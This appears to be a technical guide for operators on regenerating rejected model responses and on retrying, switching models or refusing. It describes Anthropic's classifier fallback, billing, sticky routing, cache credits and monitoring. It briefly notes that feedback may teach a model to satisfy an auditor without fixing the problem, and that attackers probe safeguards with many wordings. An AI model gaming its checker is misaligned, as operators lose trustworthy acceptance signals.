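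In one experiment, Gemma-2B had to write a 30-token text containing the word "amazing". The acceptance rate rose from 0.0023 to 0.416, which cut the average number of attempts from 435 to 2.4. In the other, a GPT-2 model had to give a happy ending to a story with an unhappy beginning. The acceptance rate rose from 0.005 to 0.306, which cut the average from 200 attempts to 3.3. Both models are small and old, and the experiments used constraints that these models rarely met.

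Training for the first experiment used 800,000 samples. Each delivered text then took about 432 fewer attempts, so the attempts saved equaled the samples used after roughly 1,900 texts, not counting the compute for the training itself. Training would save much less on the running workload, which averages 1.24 attempts per prompt with a limit of three. Even a model that always passed would save only 0.24 attempts per prompt, so an operator who needed 800,000 training samples would have to serve over 3 million prompts to save that many attempts.

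Telling the model about the constraint in the prompt also raised the acceptance rate without training, but it made the texts more alike. Prompted texts tended to have "amazing" near the beginning, while its position was fairly evenly spread in the target distribution. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, the average similarity between two texts was 0.49 with prompting and 0.37 for both training and the target. The similarity may not matter to a user who wants one answer, but it matters to someone generating a varied set of examples. In a regeneration loop, it may also make a second attempt more likely to fail for the same reason as the first.

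Kim and colleagues acknowledge that GUARD can produce undesirable responses when the filter is wrong. In the running workload, such errors would cancel most of the benefit of a low attempt limit. Half of the responses that the auditor accepts on hard prompts are bad, so a model that learned to imitate accepted responses perfectly would answer half of those prompts badly on its first attempt. Across all prompts, 5.1% of users would get a bad answer, as many as with an unlimited loop, compared with 0.57% for a single attempt by the model before this training. The acceptance rate would rise to 100%, so the operator could mistake the result for a success. The operator can avoid this by training on responses that people have labelled as good.

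### Regenerating with feedback

The operator can also tell the model why the auditor rejected its response, as DSPy's Refine does. This can save compute even if it raises the acceptance rate only slightly. Suppose the model reads the rejected response and a 50-token comment before it tries again, writing the comment takes as much compute per token as writing the response, and reading a token takes a twentieth of that. A retry with feedback then uses as much compute as 1.28 generations, compared with 1.1 for a blind retry. On a hard prompt, feedback would reduce the compute per accepted response if it raised the acceptance rate from 9.5% to just over 11%.

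Feedback probably helps most when the auditor can locate the mistake. A parser can report a missing bracket on line 12, and a unit test can give the input that failed and the expected output. A comment such as "this answer may be inaccurate" gives the model little to use, and a wrong reason can do harm. In the running workload, 29% of the first responses that the auditor rejects are good, and in those cases the model would be revising a good answer because of a mistaken objection.

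A higher acceptance rate doesn't show that feedback improves the answers, because the model may learn from the comment how to satisfy the auditor without fixing the problem. Suppose the auditor accepts 95% of good responses, and feedback on hard prompts doubles both the share of good responses and the false acceptance rate from 5% to 10%. The acceptance rate nearly doubles, from 9.5% to 18.5%, but the share of accepted answers that are bad only falls from 50% to 49%.

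To measure the effect of feedback, an operator can collect real responses that the auditor rejected on the first attempt and regenerate each one twice, once with feedback and once without. People then label the accepted responses as good or bad without knowing which method produced them. Feedback is worth keeping if it produces more good answers for the same compute and doesn't raise the share of bad answers among those accepted.

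## Retry, switch models or refuse: what providers do and charge

When the auditor rejects a response, the operator can retry the same model, switch to another model or send the user a refusal. The best choice depends on why the auditor rejected the response.

### Matching the choice to the fault

Retrying on the same model suits intermittent faults, such as a missing bracket or an overlong summary. It keeps the product's answers in one style, and the server may still have the prompt cached. Retrying does little for hard prompts, which make up 60% of those rejected once in the running workload.

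Switching models helps if the second model is strong where the first is weak. Suppose the second answers hard prompts well half the time and matches the first on easy ones. After one rejection, it produces an accepted response 67% of the time, compared with 43% for the first model, and 2.3% of its accepted responses are bad, compared with 6.6% of the first model's. If it costs five times as much per attempt, sending it only the 15% of prompts that fail once adds the cost of 0.76 first-model generations per prompt, while using it for every prompt would add the cost of four.

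Refusing is the cheapest and fastest option. It suits requests that no model should answer and prompts where a bad answer would do far more harm than no answer. How much more harm a bad answer would do also determines the limit on attempts. But some users will get no answer because the auditor wrongly rejected an acceptable response.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, switches flagged requests from a stronger model to a weaker one. Claude Fable 5.2, its most capable widely available model, could give dangerous help in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude apps therefore send flagged cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. The auditor flags the combination of topic and model, so a less capable model may answer the same request.

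### What a rejection looks like

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes the system as of November 2026. When a safety classifier stops a request, the operator's software receives a response with the stop reason "refusal". Its HTTP status code is 200, which means success, rather than an error code in the 400s or 500s. The response also includes a short explanation for display and usually names one of five categories.

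| Category | What it covers | Charged if refused before any output |
|---|---|---|
| cyber | malware, exploits and similar | no |
| bio | dangerous laboratory methods and similar | yes |
| frontier_llm | help with developing competing AI models | yes |
| reasoning_extraction | requests to write out the model's internal reasoning | yes |
| general_harms | other areas of the usage policy | no |

The category can be empty, so software should test the stop reason alone.

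According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a request that fails the API's input checks returns a 400 error, and a model that declines in its own words returns ordinary text. Only a classifier's refusal triggers Anthropic's fallback, so an operator who wants a second opinion when the model itself declines needs an auditor that recognises a refusal in ordinary text.

Sending a refused request to the same model again usually produces another refusal, because the material that triggered the classifier is still in the conversation. The user may not have typed that material. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the classifiers also read files, web search results, stored memories and content from connected services. The acceptance rate for a refused prompt on the same model is therefore close to zero, so the sensible limit on that model is one attempt.

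Requests for the model's reasoning are an exception. Anthropic recommends no fallback for them and tells developers to change the prompt instead. A common cause is an instruction to fill in a "reasoning" field before answering, which may be in a system prompt or tool description that users don't see. One such instruction could cause refusals across a whole product, and Anthropic charges for refusals in this category.

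Ordinary work also triggers the classifiers. Anthropic's launch guide *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) describes the safeguards as deliberately conservative. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, with drops of 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. These are relative reductions, so operators still have to count refusals in their own traffic.

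### Turning the fallback on

Claude's apps switch models automatically. They show a notice, label the response with the model that wrote it and stay on that model until the user changes it. If users turn switching off, a refusal pauses the conversation.

API customers get only a refusal unless they set up a fallback on each request. The simplest way is to set one parameter to "default", which lets Anthropic choose the second model by category and follows Anthropic's recommendations as they change. Customers who want to stay on models they have tested can instead list up to three, which the server tries in order. Every listed model must support the features the request uses, or the API normally rejects the request before trying any of them.

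Anthropic also supplies middleware that sits between the application and the API and resends refused requests to another model. It works on any platform, including those where the server can't switch models. Operators who need full control can write the retry code themselves.

### Refusals before and during the answer

If the classifier refuses before the model has produced any output, the user sees nothing until the second model starts, so the time to first visible text includes the failed attempt. Suppose each refusal in the running workload takes half a second, the same time a model needs to produce its first token. The user then sees text after 1.0 second instead of 0.5. With three fallback models, if only the last one answers, the wait is 2.0 seconds.

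If a refusal interrupts the stream, the user keeps the text already received. The server inserts a marker where the models switch and passes only the partial text to the second model, which continues from there. The second model doesn't receive the first model's reasoning or unfinished tool calls.

Suppose the classifier stops a 400-token answer after 200 tokens, 3.0 seconds after the request, and an equally fast second model writes the rest. The second model starts writing at 3.5 seconds and finishes at 6.0, half a second later than an uninterrupted answer. Most people won't notice the pause, because a typical reader is only about 12 words into the text when it begins.

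When the customer hasn't asked for streaming, the server discards the partial text and the second model answers from the beginning. The same refusal then delays the complete answer to 8.5 seconds. The user gets an answer written entirely by one model, so the style and approach don't change in the middle.

Continuing from partial text makes sense when the auditor objects to the direction of a response. It works poorly for factual errors, because the second model would build on the mistake. An operator whose auditor checks accuracy should discard the text from the first error onwards, or regenerate the whole response.

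If no fallback is configured, Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial output. After a mid-stream switch, the software prepares the conversation for the next turn by keeping the text and the marker but dropping the first model's reasoning and any tool call the application has not yet run. Bricken and colleagues warn that a program cannot read a tool call that is cut off in the middle.

### Staying on the second model

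After a conversation falls back to another model, Anthropic's server sends later requests in that conversation straight to the model that answered. This lasts for about an hour and applies only to requests that include the fallback setting. Anthropic calls this sticky routing. Without it, each new turn would probably start with another refusal, because the flagged text is still in the history.

The server stores a hash, a short code computed from the opening of the conversation, rather than the messages themselves. The routing is best-effort, so the operator's software must handle cases where the server tries the first model again.

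Sticky routing also lowers quality. A user who asks one flagged question about network security and then asks for help with a spreadsheet gets the weaker model for the spreadsheet too. If the user removes or rewords the flagged message, the provider tries the first model again, and the hash presumably changes as well, but starting a new conversation is simpler.

### Credit for the lost prompt cache

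Each model has its own prompt cache. When a long conversation moves to another model, the new model has to process all of it and write it to a new cache, which costs much more than reading from an existing one. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a refund that makes the retry cost what it would have if the conversation had been on the second model all along. The server and the middleware apply it automatically. An operator who writes the retry has to claim it:

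1. The software sends the original request with a header that opts in to the credit. If the classifier refuses, the response contains a token, here meaning a code that stands for the credit.
2. Within five minutes, the software sends the request to a permitted fallback model with the code attached. If the refusal allows it, the software also appends the partial answer for the second model to continue.
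3. If the API rejects the continuation, the software sends the original request unchanged, still with the code.
4. If the API rejects the code too, the software drops it and pays for the new cache.

One error means only that redemption is temporarily unavailable, so the software should retry the same request instead of moving down the list.

The retry has to match the refused request exactly in everything that shapes the prompt, including the system prompt, the messages and the tools. The model and the maximum length may change. Mismatched headers can produce the same error as a mismatched prompt, so the cause is easy to misread.

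If the first model had already run tools on Anthropic's servers, such as a web search, the credit applies only to a retry that continues the partial response, so that the tools don't run twice. Some requests, such as those that force the model to use a tool, can't continue a partial response. The operator then has to give up the credit and pay for the tools to run again. Anthropic advises showing the caller the cost or an error instead of retrying silently.

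### Which refusals cost money

If the classifier stops a response mid-stream, the customer pays for the input and for the output already sent, whatever the category. If it stops a request before any output, the customer pays only in the three categories marked in the table. Either way, the request counts towards the customer's rate limit, and the second model's answer costs extra.

In June 2026, Bricken and colleagues described a simpler rule, under which a refusal before any output cost nothing. By September, Anthropic had started charging for some of these refusals to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Free refusals let an attacker try thousands of wordings and pay only for those that succeed. But charging also penalises customers whose harmless requests the classifier wrongly stops, so Anthropic charges only in categories where it measures few false rejections.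 It may change the list of categories as those measurements change.

The charge is small for short prompts. A million refused prompts of 412 tokens each, the length in Anthropic's example, would cost about $3,300 at Fable 5.2's price. Longer prompts would cost an attacker proportionally more, and rate limits also apply.

A provider charges the full price for a finished response even if the customer's own auditor rejects it, because the provider has delivered a normal response.

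### One invoice

Suppose a user has a 20,000-token conversation with Fable 5.2, all of it cached. The next answer would take 400 tokens, but the cybersecurity classifier stops it after 200, and Opus 4.8 streams the rest. The Fable prices come from Anthropic's *Pricing* as of December 2026, and the Opus 4.8 prices come from Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), which took effect in May. Anthropic's documentation of the credit covers Fable 5.1 but does not yet name Fable 5.2, so the example assumes the same rules apply to both.

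| Item | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 reads the cached conversation | 20,000 | $0.20 | 0.4 cents |
| Fable 5.2 writes the first half | 200 | $40 | 0.8 cents |
| Opus 4.8 reads the conversation, with the credit | 20,000 | $0.50 | 1.0 cents |
| Opus 4.8 reads the partial answer | 200 | $5 | 0.1 cents |
| Opus 4.8 writes the second half | 200 | $25 | 0.5 cents |
| Total | | | 2.8 cents |

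The answer would have cost 2.0 cents without the refusal. Without the credit, the operator would have paid $6.25 per million tokens to write the conversation to a new cache for Opus 4.8, raising the total to 14.3 cents. If one request in a hundred ended this way, refusals would add 0.4% to the operator's bill with the credit and about 6% without it.

The same refusal in a request without streaming costs 3.2 cents, because Opus 4.8 writes the whole answer. If the classifier stopped the request before any output, the total would be 2.0 cents, because the customer pays nothing for the first attempt. In a category that Anthropic charges for, reading the prompt would add 0.4 cents.

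Later turns can cost more on Opus 4.8 than on Fable 5.2. Opus 4.8 has lower listed prices for input and output, but Anthropic charges 2.5 times as much to read from its cache as from Fable 5.2's. In this conversation, another 400-token answer costs 2.0 cents on either model. Once the conversation reaches 100,000 tokens, an answer of that length costs 6.0 cents on Opus 4.8 and 3.6 cents on Fable 5.2.

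### Claude on other clouds

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Claude, and Anthropic applies the same billing rules for refusals on every platform. However, Amazon Bedrock returns an error for requests with the header that turns on server-side fallback, so its customers need the middleware or their own retry code to switch models.

They can still get the credit. AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)* describes it for Fable 5, with the same five-minute limit. The refusal contains no code if the original request read nothing from the cache, since there is nothing to refund. If redemption fails, AWS tells customers to resend the request without the code.

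These rules cover refusals by Claude's own classifiers. An operator who adds a cloud provider's separate filter should send a few requests that are certain to trigger it, some with streaming and some without, and compare the responses with the next bill. The test shows how the filter reports a block, whether it keeps the partial text and which attempts the provider charges for.

### OpenAI's errors and account limits

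According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI may temporarily revoke a customer's access to models it rates High or Critical for cybersecurity if suspicious activity in the customer's traffic passes certain thresholds. Requests to these models then return an error with the code "cyber_policy". For organizations whose data it does not retain, OpenAI also acts on individual requests, and their software can receive the same error between ordinary pieces of streamed text.

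An error is more likely to trigger an operator's existing alarms than a refusal marked as a success. But the error leaves the application with half an answer, and the operator has to decide what to do next. OpenAI's guidance on these checks doesn't describe an automatic switch to another model, a credit, or a billing rule for the interrupted request.

The larger risk is that a customer's whole organization can lose access because of one person's requests. If the customer sends the end-user identifiers that OpenAI also uses for delayed streaming, OpenAI can restrict only that person instead of the whole organization, after human review and warnings. A restriction ends after seven days, and customers who think it is wrong can appeal before then.

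Automatic retries are therefore riskier here than with Claude. If each repeat of a flagged request counts towards the threshold, a loop with three attempts could bring a customer to it three times as fast. It is safer to stop after this error and log the user's identifier for review.

### Frameworks and open streams

Many developers call models through a framework such as LangChain, Pydantic AI, Guardrails AI or OpenAI's Agents SDK, which may have its own retry logic. To repair a stream after it has begun, the framework has to detect the rejection and deal with the text it has already passed on.

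Anthropic returns refusals as successful responses, so retry logic that only checks for errors will miss them. Logic that does detect them may call the model again, which starts a new answer from the beginning while part of the old one is still on the screen. Anthropic's middleware avoids both problems by checking the stop reason and adding a second model's text to the open stream. The Portkey gateway doesn't retry streamed responses.

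Frameworks change often, so an operator should test the installed version. A small fake model is enough for this. In the first run it streams three sentences and then refuses, and in the second it ends with an error instead. The operator checks whether the answer on screen stops without explanation, starts again from the top, or continues properly. In a third run the fake model refuses before any output, which shows whether the framework can at least retry when the user has seen nothing.

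If the framework fails the test, the operator can hold each response until the auditor accepts it, so the framework never has to repair an open stream.

### What to log

For every attempt, the software should record the prompt's class, the model that wrote the response, the auditor's verdict, the tokens used and the time. Four measurements then cover most problems: attempts per answer, the acceptance rate for each prompt class, the longest waits, and the share of accepted responses that people find to be bad when they check a sample.

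The table shows three of these for the running workload with a limit of three attempts, and the share of prompts left unanswered. The last two columns show what happens when the auditor has broken.

| | Working auditor | Accepts everything | Rejects everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per prompt | 1.24 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Prompts left unanswered | 7.4% | 0% | 100% |
| 95th percentile wait | 17.4 s | 5.8 s | 17.4 s |
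| Bad responses among those delivered | 1.5% | 11.3% | none delivered |

An auditor that accepts everything improves every automated metric, so only people who read the accepted responses will find the fault.

Checking 200 accepted responses a week is enough to notice a complete failure of the auditor, because people would find about 23 bad responses instead of 3, but it is too few to detect a gradual decline. If the auditor's false acceptance rate doubled to 10%, they would find about 6, and they would find that many or more in one week out of twelve even if the auditor were working normally. Responses accepted on a second or third attempt deserve extra checks because they are bad far more often, but the operator then has to weight the results to get the overall rate of bad responses.

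By tracking acceptance rates separately for each class, an operator can tell whether the prompts or the system have changed. If hard prompts became twice as common in the running workload, the acceptance rate for first attempts would fall from 84.8% to about 76.5%. It would fall just as far if a model update lowered the acceptance rate on easy prompts from 93% to 84%. The operator can ignore the first change or route the hard prompts elsewhere, but should investigate the second.

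Logs should record which model gave each answer. Otherwise, after a fallback from Fable to Opus, the operator will attribute Opus's answers to Fable.

### How failures look

In a retry storm, requests rise suddenly with no rise in users. In the running workload, an auditor that starts rejecting everything multiplies the number of attempts by 2.4. The extra load slows the servers, more requests time out, and the software retries those too. Retries also multiply across layers. If the application, the framework and the client library each allow three attempts, one question can cause 27 calls.

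Anthropic advises setting a retry budget per request rather than per turn or session, because an agent and its subagents may all receive refusals within one turn. But this doesn't limit the total number of retries. An agent with 1,000 subagents and three attempts per request could make 3,000 calls at a single step, so the operator also needs an alarm or a cap on total attempts per minute.

When a fallback model runs out of capacity, refusals rise with traffic. If the fallback model is overloaded or over its rate limit, Anthropic's server returns the original refusal and names a model to try directly. That name is the clearest sign that the fallback model lacks capacity. Sticky routing keeps later turns of a conversation on the fallback model, so it handles more requests than the number of refusals suggests. If 90 conversations fall back and each continues for four more turns, the fallback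 model has to handle 450 requests.

The same effect can hide unanswered prompts. Anthropic suggests counting refusals and fallback answers and raising an alarm when the two counts differ. Suppose 10 of 100 refusals never get an answer, and the other 90 conversations continue as above, with five fallback answers each. The log then contains 450 fallback answers, and the difference between the counts doesn't reveal the 10 failures. Counting only fallback answers that follow a refusal within the same request avoids this problem.

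When refusals are recorded as successes, the error rate doesn't rise even as users complain about blank answers. This is a particular risk for large overnight jobs. Anthropic's batch service marks a refused item as "succeeded" and doesn't offer a server-side fallback, so the operator has to find the refused items and resubmit them. An alarm based on the share of responses with no text can help detect these refusals.

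Refusals can also come from a single part of the product that lacks the fallback setting. Bricken and colleagues point out that retry buttons, regeneration features and subagents often build their own requests and omit it. Measuring the refusal rate separately for each part of the code that sends requests will quickly reveal the problem.

Duplicated partial text looks like an answer that begins again halfway down the screen. It usually means the software started a new response without clearing the old one or passing it to the second model to continue. The software can detect most cases by checking whether the first few words after a switch repeat the opening of the answer. That check misses a reworded opening, so the people who review accepted responses should also see some answers that switched models midway.
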